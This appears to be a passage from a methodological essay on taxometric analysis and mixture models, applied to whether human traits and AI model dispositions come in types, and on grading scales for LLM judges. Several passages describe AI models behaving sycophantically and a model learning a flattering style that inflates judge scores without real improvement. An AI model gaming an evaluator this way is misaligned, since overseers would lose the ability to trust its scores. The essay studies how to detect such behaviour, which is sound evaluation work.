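| Data | MAMBAC | MAXEIG | L-Mode | Mean CCFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, ideal | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
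| Two groups, difficult | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Continuum, ideal | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Continuum, difficult | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The difficult continuum produced a wavy MAMBAC curve and a bumpy MAXEIG curve that reasonable people could have disagreed about, but the index still clearly indicated a continuum. The 0.89 for the ideal groups is optimistic because Ruscio and Wang supplied the true membership of every case. When they instead tried a range of possible taxon sizes and averaged the results, the index fell to 0.72. The procedures are also better at detecting a taxon than at estimating its size. In the difficult two-group set, the taxon made up 25% of the sample, but the usual formulas estimated about 40%.

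### What the data must be like

Ruscio and Wang list the usual requirements, which come from Meehl's advice and later simulations:

| Feature of the data | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| Sample size | at least 300 cases |
| Size of the taxon | at least 50 cases and 10% of the sample |
| Number of indicators | at least 2 (3 for MAXEIG and L-Mode) |
| Possible values per indicator | at least 4 |
| Difference between the groups on each indicator | at least 1.25 standard deviations |
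| Correlation between indicators within each group | at most 0.30 |

Data that narrowly miss one requirement can still work if they are strong in other respects. The last two requirements, on the difference between groups and the correlation within them, are linked. When the groups differ by 1.25 standard deviations, an even mix adds only 0.39 to the covariance. A within-group correlation of 0.30 would add almost as much in every slice, whether or not the groups are mixed there.

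The requirement of four possible values rules out yes/no indicators. An evaluator who has reduced every harm grade to "harmful" or "harmless" may therefore no longer be able to test whether those two categories are real. Averaging many such labels into a behavior rate avoids this problem.

Passing these checks isn't evidence of a taxon, because researchers must first divide the cases into groups, and they can do that with any data, just as they can split any data at the median. Ruscio and Wang cut their ideal continuum in half and found that the halves differed by an average of 1.63 standard deviations, with average within-group correlations of 0.11 and 0.22. Those figures comfortably meet the requirements, even though the continuum contains no real groups.

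### What researchers found in people

Psychologists have applied these procedures to more than a hundred traits and disorders. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011) reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles, with 533,377 participants in total. The original researchers had concluded in favor of a taxon in 38.9% of the findings, but the better and more recent studies found taxa much less often. After adjusting for such differences, the review estimated the true share at 14%.

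By 2020, enough studies had used the fit index for a meta-analysis. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues collected 317 findings from 183 articles and treated a CCFI from 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous. They counted 240 dimensional findings, 53 taxonic and 24 ambiguous, and rounded the ratio of dimensional to taxonic findings to five to one. The average CCFI was 0.40. It was 0.42 for mental disorders and 0.36 for normal psychological differences, but the gap wasn't significant. None of the 17 areas of research clearly favored taxa.

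Haslam and colleagues looked for traits where most findings were taxonic and at least two research groups had found a taxon. Seven traits met both criteria: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk, pedophilia and biological sex. The evidence for most of them is weak. The first five have only one replication each, and pedophilia has four taxonic findings and three non-taxonic ones.

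The meta-analysis also compared these results with 185 findings from studies that hadn't used the index. Of those, 57.8% were taxonic, compared with 16.7% of the findings made with it. Haslam and colleagues report that studies with the index were 4.88 times more likely to find a dimension, after controlling for the area of research. This must be an odds ratio, since 42% of the findings without the index were already non-taxonic and 4.88 times that would exceed 100%.

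The contrast is clearest for schizotypy, the trait for which Meehl invented the method. There, 29 of 33 findings obtained without the index supported a taxon, compared with 1 of 11 obtained with it.

### Why so many early types were spurious

Before the index, researchers judged the curves by eye against published examples, which Meehl and his colleague Leslie Yonce had generated from bell-shaped data. Anyone with skewed indicators was therefore using the wrong reference. A curve rising to the right could mean a small taxon or a skewed continuum, and a researcher who hoped for a taxon could easily take it as evidence of one.

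The reasoning in the early studies also favored taxa. Ruscio notes that many researchers described their aim as detecting a taxon. On that view, a peaked curve supported a taxon, but a flat curve, like a failure to reject a null hypothesis, supported neither a taxon nor a continuum. Comparison with simulated data can support either structure, because a study's curve can closely match the curve simulated from a continuum and poorly match the one simulated from groups.

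Some apparent types come from the way researchers assemble the sample. If they recruit patients at a clinic and healthy people at a university and merge the two groups, people in the middle of the range will be missing, and even a continuous trait will appear to have two types. The fit index doesn't protect against this error, since the sample really does contain two clusters. The same gap would appear in a study that pooled ordinary AI models with models deliberately trained to misbehave. *Categories or dimensions?*, a critical review of taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders, found a marked risk of this bias in the studies that supported an autism taxon, which weakens one of the better-known candidates on the list above. Across the whole literature, however, Haslam and colleagues found no significant link between merged samples and higher CCFI values, so this bias can't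 explain most of the early taxa.

Raters' expectations can also make a continuous trait look as if it comes in types, as Beauchaine and Waters showed in 2003 by changing what observers expected. This is probably also a concern when a language model is the judge, because its instructions often describe two contrasting kinds of response.

### Latent class, latent profile and factor mixture models

Many researchers look for types with a different family of methods, which fit a complete statistical model to the data and estimate who belongs to which class. The main versions differ in the data they use and in how much variation they allow within a class.

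| Model | Indicators | What separates the classes | Differences within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class | categories, such as yes or no | the probability of each answer | chance only |
| Latent profile | scores | the average scores | usually unrelated noise |
| Factor mixture | either | averages, and sometimes other features | a continuous trait plus noise |
| Ordinary factor model | usually scores | there are no classes | a continuous trait plus noise |

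These models can handle three or more classes, whereas taxometric analysis only tests whether there are two groups or a continuum. They also give each case a probability of belonging to each class, which is useful if the classes are real.

A good fit doesn't establish that a trait comes in types. Stamovlasis and Vaiopoulou (2025) point out in *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* that a continuous factor model can often fit the same data as a latent class model. The two invented populations above are an example, since they have identical variances and correlations. A standard latent profile model assumes that indicators are unrelated within each class. If they all reflect one continuous trait, the model can account for their correlations only by dividing the trait into classes. This typically produces a "low", a "medium" and a "high" class that differ by a similar amount on every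 indicator. A factor mixture model avoids this particular problem by allowing for a continuous trait within each class.

Skewed data cause false classes even in factor mixture models if the model assumes bell-shaped scores within each class. If 10% of a sample forms a group whose average is 3 standard deviations above everyone else's, the combined scores have a skewness of about 0.80. A single continuous trait can have the same skewness, for example because a questionnaire has many items that only severe cases endorse. One bell curve can't reproduce the long tail, so adding a second class improves the fit whether or not a second group exists.

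Large samples make researchers more likely to mistake skewed data for a new type. Researchers commonly choose the number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. The reward grows in proportion to the sample size, but the penalty grows only with its logarithm. Suppose an extra class needs six parameters and improves the log-likelihood by 0.01 per case because the data are slightly skewed. With 1,000 cases, the reward is 20 and the penalty is 41, so the researcher rejects the class. With 10,000 cases, the reward is 200 and the penalty is 55, so the researcher reports a new type.

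Bauer and Curran demonstrated the problem in 2003 with growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. They simulated data from a single population and found that the usual criteria correctly favored one class when the data were bell-shaped, but favored more than one when they weren't. In real research nobody knows the true number of classes, so a good fit with two would have looked like evidence of two real groups.

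The best-known recent dispute is about personality. In 2018, Gerlach and colleagues analyzed questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people and reported four personality types, which they called average, self-centered, reserved and role model. Mixture models find too many clusters, and theirs initially gave more than a dozen, so they kept only those whose centers were clearly more crowded than the same places in randomized data. In 2019, Freudenstein and colleagues questioned whether the four types were robust and whether they covered everybody. In 2020, Katahira and colleagues argued that the comparison with randomized data wasn't enough of a safeguard, because skewed data without any clusters could produce similar types.

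The critics have the stronger case if "type" means a taxon. A crowded region in a continuous distribution isn't a separate kind of person, and Gerlach and colleagues mostly described their types as such regions. With so many respondents, even slight departures from a bell shape would make a mixture model add clusters. The evidence for types would be more convincing if type membership predicted something about people that their five trait scores did not, even after allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions.

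Running a mixture model alongside taxometrics is only a partial check, because an artificially mixed sample would mislead both methods in the same direction. Six of the 14 articles in *Categories or dimensions?* also used some form of clustering, and researchers generally took the results as further support for types, but four of the six had a risk of artificially mixed samples.

### Objections to taxometric analysis

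Haslam and colleagues consider the worry that taxometric studies miss rare taxa and so mistake them for continua. They reply that findings have become more dimensional as samples have grown, and that larger samples gave slightly lower CCFI values. Their best evidence comes from comparing studies of mental disorders in the general population with studies in clinical samples, where the supposed taxon should be far more common. The mean CCFI was 0.410 in the general population and 0.401 in clinical samples.

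This makes it unlikely that rare taxa explain the overall pattern, but it doesn't rule them out in a particular instance. If one case in a thousand belonged to a taxon, a random sample would need about 50,000 cases to contain 50 members, and they would make up only 0.1% of it, far below the recommended 10%. Simulated comparison data help detect small taxa, but there is no reason to expect them to help enough to detect one this rare. This limitation matters for AI evaluation because a rare and dangerous kind of model might be the most important one to find.

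Another problem is that the CCFI's high accuracy figures come from data simulated from the same two structures that the index compares. Real traits may have three groups, a continuum with a crowded region, or several dimensions. Ruscio and colleagues varied their simulations widely, including skewness of up to 2.6 and very unequal variances in the two groups, so the method is fairly robust to messy data. But it is less clear what a CCFI of 0.6 means when neither structure is right.

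The accuracy figures also depend on taxa being as common as continua. If only 5% of traits were taxonic and the index misclassified 2% of taxonic traits and 2% of continuous ones, more than a quarter of taxonic results would be false. A single taxonic finding is therefore weaker evidence than an accuracy of 98% suggests, and Haslam and colleagues were right to insist on replication.

Researchers also still have a lot of freedom to choose indicators and samples, as Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge, and even sensible choices can bias the result. In one of their simulations, removing two indicators known to be weak raised the accuracy of detecting real groups from 94.9% to 98.5%, but it also raised the share of continua mistaken for groups from 7.3% to 13.0%. Researchers who drop weak indicators until the curves look clean are therefore more likely to conclude that there is a taxon.

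Researchers can also interpret the same index values differently. Stamovlasis and Vaiopoulou analyzed the learning goals of about 2,000 Greek students and got 0.30 from MAMBAC, 0.54 from MAXEIG and 0.27 from L-Mode. They called the structure ambiguous because the procedures disagreed, although the mean of 0.37 counts as dimensional under either of the usual bands. This analysis combined three kinds of goal. When they tested each kind separately, all three looked clearly dimensional, with means between 0.24 and 0.28. It makes sense to test one trait at a time, because the question of whether a trait comes in types has no single answer when the indicators measure several traits.

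## Do AI models fall into types?

Nobody has shown that AI models fall into types. Researchers have sorted language models into personas, archetypes and Myers-Briggs types, but with methods that would assign labels to any data. There seems to be no published taxometric analysis of language models. Running one would be harder than it is for people, partly because it isn't obvious what should count as one case.

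### What counts as one case

A study of language models could count models, training runs, personas or responses, and a "type" means something different each time.

| One case is | A type would be | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| a released model | a kind of model | there are few models, and many are related |
| one training run of a fixed recipe | a kind of outcome of training | several hundred runs cost a lot |
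| a persona that a model plays | a kind of character | researchers choose the personas |
| a response | a kind of answer | every model may give both kinds |

Released models are the natural choice for comparing products. Meyer and colleagues tested 56, and Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analyzed 80. Taxometric procedures usually need 300 cases, with at least 50 in the taxon, but a taxon that made up 10% of 80 models would have only eight.

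Many of these models are also related to one another. Meyer and colleagues count the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents because they are distinct trained systems, but they concede that what makes a "model individual" is an open question. If 80 models come from 12 equally large families and half of the variation in a trait lies between families, they provide about as much information about the trait's average as 21 unrelated models would.

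Model families can also look like types. Zhao and colleagues found that almost every OpenAI model scored below average on a factor they call planfulness. A researcher who pooled OpenAI's models with those of a high-scoring company could find two real groups in a taxometric analysis, but the groups would just be the two companies' models.

Comparing repeated training runs of a single recipe avoids both problems. A team can produce as many runs as it can pay for, and all of them are equally related. However, the results apply only to that recipe.

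Personas are easy to produce, but the researcher decides which ones to include, and leaving out intermediate ones creates an artificial gap. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps character traits inside three open models. Four dimensions account for 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. In all three, the strongest dimension runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive. Principal component analysis always returns continuous axes, so this result doesn't show that the traits form a continuum. Two well-separated groups would also produce a strong axis, running from one group to the other.

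Responses are the most plentiful cases to study. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that many reliability studies treat a single model as a population of responses to different prompts, while others treat it as one individual. Findings about a population of responses don't carry over to a population of models, or vice versa. For example, refusals and compliances could be two clearly separate kinds of response even if models' refusal rates varied smoothly from 1% to 99%.

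### Typologies that can't return "no types"

*Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Wan, 2025) presents the most elaborate typology of models. GPT-4o wrote the study's 640 statements about society, 160 for each of four worldviews: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. Models rated their agreement from 1 to 5. A factor model reduced each model's answers to four scores, and a Gaussian mixture model sorted the scores into six personas, with names such as "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and "Structured Institutionalist".

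The abstract reports profiles across 28 models, but the typology covers only nine. Of its six personas, three contain one model each and three contain two.

Li and colleagues used the BIC to choose the number of personas, trying every number from two to six. A single persona wasn't an option, so the search couldn't have shown that there are no types. The best score came at six, the highest number they tried, which suggests that a larger number might have scored even better.

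Nine models with four scores each give 36 numbers, and six profiles require 24 averages before the mixture model estimates anything else. A profile with one member has no spread. If the mixture model estimates a separate spread for each profile, it can keep narrowing the bell curve for that one-member profile, and the fit improves without limit unless the software stops it. With nine cases, the BIC penalty is only about 2.2 per parameter, which does little to prevent this.

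The labels are questionable too. InternLM, the "Disillusioned Egalitarian", had the lowest average agreement with egalitarian statements of all nine models (4.22). DeepSeek had the highest (4.56) but got the lowest egalitarianism score from the factor model. Across the nine models, the factor scores for egalitarianism correlate at about −0.9 with the plain averages. The most likely explanation is that the factor was reversed, so that higher scores meant less agreement with egalitarian statements. This is an easy mistake to make because a factor's direction is arbitrary until the researcher fixes it.

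Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's answers change when it is told what others think, and the results further undermine the typology. Under the basic prompt, the nine models' averages for individualism span only 0.31 points, from 3.90 to 4.21. One sentence telling Gemma that none of its five peers had agreed with it lowered its average from 4.06 to 2.98, a drop more than three times as large as that span. Li and colleagues conclude that models have coherent worldviews "rather than simply interpolating across ideological spectrums", but they never considered a spectrum in their analysis, so it can't support this conclusion.

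*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) also groups models by their personality scores, but it includes only a handful of models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Clustering so few models may help to display them, but it can't reveal much about models in general.

### Archetypes that are really scales

Some typologies are continuous measurements with colorful names. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as orderly and chaotic. They placed each model on six axes that earlier work had derived from ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. One axis runs from Fool to Hero and another from Angel to Demon. GPT-5.0 scored as a "Traditionalist-Hero-Angel", and its closest matches include the android Data from *Star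 Trek*.

Prama and colleagues call a model a "Hero" if it scores high on a scale. They ran no clustering and no test for groups, so their archetypes are not evidence for or against the existence of types.

They do report a clear divide between closed and open models. One measure is how well each of a model's self-ratings can be predicted from its other ratings, given how traits go together in fictional characters. The closed models score between 0.76 and 0.87 on it, and no open model scores above 0.49.

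However, DeepSeek V3, which scores 0.77, is listed as an open model but counted as a closed one in these results. Its weights are public, so it belongs with the open models. Moving it there makes the two groups overlap, because the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.76. Most of the other open models are also much smaller than the closed ones. The paper gives the temperature as 1.0 for every model in one passage and as zero for the closed models in another. If the closed models did run at zero, some of the noise in the open models' profiles may come from their higher temperature.

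The failures in the paper's title come from news reports and court cases, such as one in which lawyers filed citations that ChatGPT had invented. Prama and colleagues didn't measure failures in the 22 models, so nobody can tell from this study whether a "Hero" fails less often than a "Fool".

### Myers-Briggs types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire for people, divides each of four scales in two and gives the result as four letters. The E in ENTJ means that the person falls on the extraverted side of the first scale. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, says the two sides of each scale differ in kind, so that everybody prefers either Thinking or Feeling.

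Its own retest figures are what we would expect if its types came from cutting continuous scores. In a sample of 1,721 people who took the test twice within 15 weeks, the four scales had retest correlations of 0.81 to 0.86, yet only about half of people get the same four letters the second time. If each scale were a bell-shaped score cut at the median, the arcsine formula given earlier would give an 80–83% chance of getting the same letter twice on each scale, and a 43% chance of getting the same four letters if the scales are independent.

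The company replies that 50% is eight times the rate expected by chance, and that nobody judges other personality tests by whether a whole combination of categories stays the same. Both points are fair, but other tests mostly avoid the problem by reporting scores instead of categories. The company adds that when one letter changes, it is usually the one that was originally least clear. Again, this is what happens when a cut-off runs through a crowded part of a scale.

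*Are Jungian Preferences Really Categorical?* (2003) tested the theory directly by applying two taxometric procedures to the Myers-Briggs and two related questionnaires. The results suggested that none of the three measures a taxon. The study predates the comparison curve fit index, but older studies were more likely to report a false taxon than to miss a real one, so its negative result is fairly credible.

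Myers-Briggs types fail even in people, for whom they were designed, so there is little reason to expect them in language models. *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (2023) nevertheless assigned types to six models, and reported that ChatGPT was an ENTJ and GPT-4 an INTJ. Some of the others, such as Bloom, scored close to the middle of the scales, where a small change in the answers can flip a letter. Models in the same series often shared letters, which is another example of the family problem.

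*The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024) handled the noise more carefully by giving each model the questionnaire 30 times with the answer options in random order. Results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 stabilized in fewer than ten runs, while those for Llama 2 and an early InternLM model took 20 to 30. For every model and scale, at least three quarters of the runs fell on the same side of 50%, and the paper takes this as a sign that the test works.

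That standard is quite low. If each letter came up in exactly three quarters of the runs, independently of the others, a model would get its usual four-letter type in only 32% of them. Averaging over 30 runs gives a stable label, but so would averaging any score that isn't exactly 50%.

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how often a model's four-letter type changes between runs, but *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports how much scores vary when models repeat a Big Five questionnaire. The variance of the agreeableness score was 1.7 for DeepSeek and 9.3 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. So the same test can be acceptably repeatable for one model and mostly noise for another.

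### What the questionnaires pick up

All of these typologies rely on models' self-reports, which Meyer and colleagues give the strongest reason to distrust. Their 29 instruments were five personality scales from the 300-item questionnaire and 24 measures of risk preference, some of which were tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

To estimate that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, they correlated the models' average answers to statements that point towards a trait with their average answers to statements that point away from it. A positive correlation means that bias outweighs the trait. The correlations were +0.61 to +0.81 among models and −0.69 to −0.82 among people. The share of variation due to bias is

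share due to bias = (1 + r)/2

where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, r was 0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, which gives 84% and 9%.

The bias toward high numbers can easily be mistaken for a coherent personality. On instruments where all or nearly all items point the same way, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, higher than people's. On balanced instruments, the average was close to zero. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between balance and apparent consistency was −0.95. A mixture model or taxometric analysis of scores from unbalanced instruments may therefore just sort AI models by how readily they choose high numbers.

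The worldview questionnaire may have this problem. Li and colleagues report reliabilities above 0.99 for all four worldviews. With 160 statements per worldview, an average correlation between statements of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to produce that figure. Meyer and colleagues found correlations of that size that were mostly due to bias. If the statements within a worldview are mostly worded in the same direction, a reliability of 0.99 is poor evidence of a worldview.

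Repeating the same questionnaire wouldn't expose the problem, because each model's bias kept its direction and size within a questionnaire. The bias was less consistent between questionnaires and tasks. A typology based on bias could therefore replicate when the same items were reused but fail to replicate when they were reworded.

Meyer and colleagues don't conclude that models lack dispositions. Some of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a language model, so a better instrument might find more. The bias was also weaker in the ten proprietary models, but ten is too few for firm conclusions. Still, a questionnaire that barely measures a trait can't establish that models fall into types.

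### Traits inferred from actions

Zhao and colleagues studied how models behave rather than how they answer questionnaires. They collected 345,667 records of AI agents working on tasks such as software engineering and analyzed a sample of 27,803. The agents ran in 50 harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The researchers used a statistical model to remove the average effects of the task and the harness, so that an AI model wouldn't look cautious merely because it had worked in a setup that encouraged caution.

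They began with 318 features, such as how often an agent returns to planning or uses the word "we", and kept those that passed three tests:

| Requirement | Features left |
|---|---|
| similar values when the runs on a task are split in half | 179 |
| similar differences between models on different tasks | 118 |
| at least 10% of the remaining variance lies between models | 79 |

Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six factors. Two describe actions (planful and deliberate) and four describe language (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). These factors barely correlated with the models' self-reported Big Five scores, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. Even the energetic factor and self-reported extraversion correlated at only 0.07. In people, self-reports correlate with matching behavior at about 0.30.

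This is better evidence for stable dispositions than any questionnaire has provided, but much of it concerns style. "Responsible" models write "we", "please" and "thanks", but using these words is weak evidence that they behave responsibly. The 10% threshold is also lenient, since a feature can pass it when 90% of the variance lies between runs of the same model.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test for types, and factor analysis alone can't do so. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B score high on the absolutist factor, which reflects words such as "never" and "always", while most other models score near the average. These three could be a small taxon or the tail of a skewed continuum. Three models out of 80 are far too few to tell, and this factor was also the least stable when the researchers left out one task at a time.

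A sample like this one could also produce spurious groups because it spans several generations of models. Newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and much less "responsible" (−0.68). A researcher who sampled old and new models but few in between might mistake a gradual trend for two types.

### A test that would settle the question

Research on people gives some reason to expect continua, since Haslam and colleagues found that only about one in six taxometric findings that used the fit index favored a taxon. But models could be different, because developers can decide to train a behavior in or leave it out. A company that trains one of its models to refuse every medical question has created a real category, which researchers could identify from the training records without taxometrics. It is still unclear whether dispositions that nobody intended also come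 in types.

A convincing test could train the same model 600 times with one recipe, changing only the random seed. A taxon that made up 10% of these runs would usually have more than the required 50 members, whereas with 300 runs it would have about 30. Training 600 models from scratch is realistic only for small ones. Fine-tuning an existing model 600 times takes much less computation, but it can reveal only types that arise during fine-tuning. Every run should start from the same point, because runs that start from different half-trained versions of a model would form groups based on their shared starting points.

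The team also needs at least three indicators of one disposition, all based on behavior. For sycophancy, these could be how often the model:

- abandons a correct answer when the user objects
- praises a weak essay
- endorses a user's false belief.

With 200 prompts per indicator, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In yes-or-no prompts, "yes" should be the sycophantic answer half the time, so that a general readiness to agree cancels out. Using a different judge for each indicator would also help, because a single judge biased against the writing style of certain runs could raise all three of their rates and create a correlation unrelated to sycophancy.

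The team would then run MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode and compare the curves with those from simulated data that have the same skew as the real rates, one set generated from a continuum and another from two groups. It should decide in advance which indicators to use and which results will count as ambiguous, because dropping weak indicators later makes a false taxon more likely. Two peaks in a histogram of the runs would be a good reason to run this analysis, but not a substitute for it.

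Because the team controls the training, it can add a check that psychologists can't. In one extra set of runs, it could add the same dose of sycophantic examples to 10% of the runs and none to the others, which should create two groups. In another set, it could vary the dose evenly from zero upwards, which should create a continuum. If the analysis can't tell these two sets apart, its result for the ordinary runs means little. (The second set isn't a perfect control, since behavior might change abruptly at a certain dose.)

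A taxon in the ordinary runs would show that this recipe has two kinds of outcome, but released models might not fall into the same two kinds, because developers use different recipes and choose which runs to release. The team could test how general the result is by repeating the experiment with other base models and recipes.

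## Choosing the number of grades and the number of samples

Whether or not models fall into types, an evaluator has to decide how many grades the judge can give and how many answers to collect for each prompt. Three to five grades seem to suit most judges. A verdict on a single prompt can require twenty or more answers, while an average over a large benchmark often needs only one per prompt.

### What a third grade adds

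Suppose a judge rates a model's answers from 0 to 100, and an answer passes if it scores 50 or more. Further training of the model moves every rating twice as far from 50, so a 40 becomes a 30 and a 60 becomes a 70. The good answers have improved and the bad ones have got worse, but no answer switches between pass and fail. An evaluator who sees only passes and fails can't detect the change, however many answers there are.

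Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, calls this a stretch (it can also be a squeeze towards the cut-off) and works out when it is invisible. If the ratings follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for a cut-off c

share that passes = Φ((μ − c)/σ)

A stretch multiplies μ − c and σ by the same number, so the fraction doesn't change. Correlations between ratings also stay the same, and if the judge rates seven criteria, so does the share of answers with each combination of passes and fails.

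A third grade requires a second cut-off, c₂. The shares above the two cut-offs give (μ − c)/σ and (μ − c₂)/σ, which differ by (c₂ − c)/σ. If the cut-offs stay fixed, this difference changes whenever σ does. In the table below, "partly met" starts at 30 and "fully met" at 50, and the stretch multiplies every distance from 50 by 1.5.

| Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Not met | Partly met | Fully met |
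|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stretch | 40 | 20 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| After the stretch | 35 | 30 | 43% | 26% | 31% |

The pass rate is 31% both times, but the share of answers that completely miss the criterion rises from 31% to 43%.

Cole proves that if the ratings are jointly bell-shaped, two fixed cut-offs, which give three grades, rule out every stretch. A fourth or fifth grade removes no more of this ambiguity, but it does keep more information when answers are limited. Each criterion needs its own middle grade, because even one yes/no criterion among graded ones can hide a stretch.

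Behavior rates also don't measure how far a response is from the cut-off. The problem is worse when a developer uses the verdicts as a reward in training, because a pass/fail reward doesn't penalize the model further when its failed answers get worse.

To test the theorem, Cole trained a small model by reinforcement learning on MATH (mathematics problems) and SciBench (college-level science). A larger model graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. Cole fitted bell curves to 8,192 early answers from each benchmark and stretched one criterion at a time, which gave 14 cases. With pass/fail labels, nothing changed in any case, which is mathematically guaranteed. With three grades, a stretch of 1.5 shifted between 2% and 11% of the probability to other combinations of grades. A statistical test on 1,024 answers would have detected each of the 14 stretches at least 96.5% of the time.

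That figure is a best case, because the test used the exact distributions and Cole had created the stretches artificially. The result requires the cut-offs to stay fixed, and Cole found signs that they moved a little during training. It also requires the judge to use the middle grade, which it did for about 17% of ratings overall but only 7% on one criterion, where the second cut-off would be hard to locate.

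### What no number of grades reveals

Cole models ordinary improvement as a rise in one underlying ability, which raises each criterion's score in proportion to how strongly that score depends on the ability. A misleading change that raises the scores in the same proportions looks identical. For example, a model might learn a confident, flattering style that leads the judge to give higher scores on every criterion.

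Cole constructed two versions of a model whose implied accuracy on MATH differed by 18 percentage points, even though each of the 2,187 combinations of grades had the same frequency in both. A continuous score wouldn't distinguish the versions, because the scores also have the same distribution. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as answer keys, an independent judge or a person who reads the responses.

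It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Cole ran four searches for naturally occurring examples and found none. Ten training runs designed to reward presentation over soundness all left traces that ordinary improvement couldn't explain. Any finite set of grades also hides changes within a grade, and a finer scale does help with those.

The model of ordinary improvement predicted later grades on MATH and SciBench much better than the assumption that nothing had changed, with errors of 0.119 against 0.322 on MATH. On a third benchmark, HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, it did worse than that assumption (0.142 against 0.106). Cole suspects this is because clinical tasks are so varied that models improve on one criterion at a time.

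The theorem about stretches doesn't depend on a single underlying ability, so this failure doesn't refute it. But nobody can use this model on HealthBench to tell ordinary improvement from something suspicious. The same may well be true of dispositions, since an AI can become less flattering without becoming less deceptive.

### The case for few grades

Judges may not use a long scale, such as 0 to 100, consistently, even though more grades can capture more information. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numeric scales, using a panel of twelve people and a panel of six language models. Both panels were highly reliable on every scale, but people and models agreed best with each other on a scale from 0 to 5, as they did on most of the benchmarks and for most of the individual models.

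In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with less evidence. The benchmark tests whether assistants misuse stored memories about a user, for instance by flattering the user's known beliefs. Before choosing a rubric, they had three judges grade 30 samples on scales with five to ten grades.

| Number of grades | Exact agreement between judges | Spread between judges, relative to the scale |
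|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.088 |

Most of the drop in exact agreement from 40% to 13% could be an artifact, as the next part explains. The last column is a fairer comparison, and there the five-grade rubric is only slightly ahead. With 30 samples, the difference between 0.073 and 0.080 could easily be chance. These results are only a weak reason to use five grades rather than ten. They don't support using only two, because the comparison included no rubric with fewer than five grades.

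The best evidence for using a plain yes or no comes from *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026). Sun and Zhang gave AI agents written memories of a small grid world, changed some of the squares, and asked the agents which memories were out of date. GPT-4o answered either with yes or no, or with a score from 0 to 1, which Sun and Zhang converted to yes or no using three different cut-offs. Precision is the share of flagged memories that were out of date, recall is the share of outdated memories that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

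| GPT-4o's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut at 0.3 | 0.603 | 0.987 | 0.749 |
| Score cut at 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.838 |
| Score cut at 0.7 | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.881 |
| Direct yes or no | 0.856 | 0.984 | 0.914 |

F1 was still rising at the highest cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.8 might have matched the yes/no answers. But the yes/no answers had both higher precision and higher recall than the score cut at 0.5, so a badly placed cut-off can't fully explain the difference. The model seems to have answered the direct yes/no question more accurately than it assigned scores.

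The same score also meant different things for different models. When GPT-4o gave a score of 0.6, the memory was out of date about 80% of the time, compared with about 35% for Claude. Sun and Zhang conclude that no single cut-off works for every model and that yes/no answers avoid the problem. But a yes/no question only moves the cut-off into the model, where the evaluator can't see or adjust it.

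The task also suits a yes/no answer, since each square in the grid had either changed or stayed the same. Harm and flattery vary by degree, so the result may not apply to them.

### Why merging grades raises agreement

Raw agreement can't show that a coarse scale is better, because merging grades almost always increases it. Even a scale with only one grade, which provides no information, would produce perfect agreement. Suppose two judges' readings of an answer always differ by 5 points out of 100. The judges give different grades only when a grade boundary falls between their readings. If the readings are spread evenly, the judges agree about 95% of the time with two grades, 79% with five and 53% with ten, even though their readings are equally far apart in each case. With a gap of 9 points, agreement falls from 60% with five grades to 11% with ten, a steeper drop than in the PersistBench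 comparison.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, doesn't always rise when raw agreement does. Larsen published how many times two judges gave each pair of labels to 35,005 responses, so we can merge "partial" with the label on either side of it and recalculate both measures.

| Labels | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, partial, comply | 89.1% | 0.62 |
| Partial counted as refuse | 94.2% | 0.55 |
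| Partial counted as comply | 92.2% | 0.72 |

Both mergers increase raw agreement, but counting partial answers as refusals lowers kappa, while counting them as compliance raises it. Raw agreement is higher with the first merger because both judges rarely label a response "comply", so they would agree 87% of the time by chance alone. The judges also seem to distinguish full refusals from everything else more consistently than they distinguish partial from full compliance.

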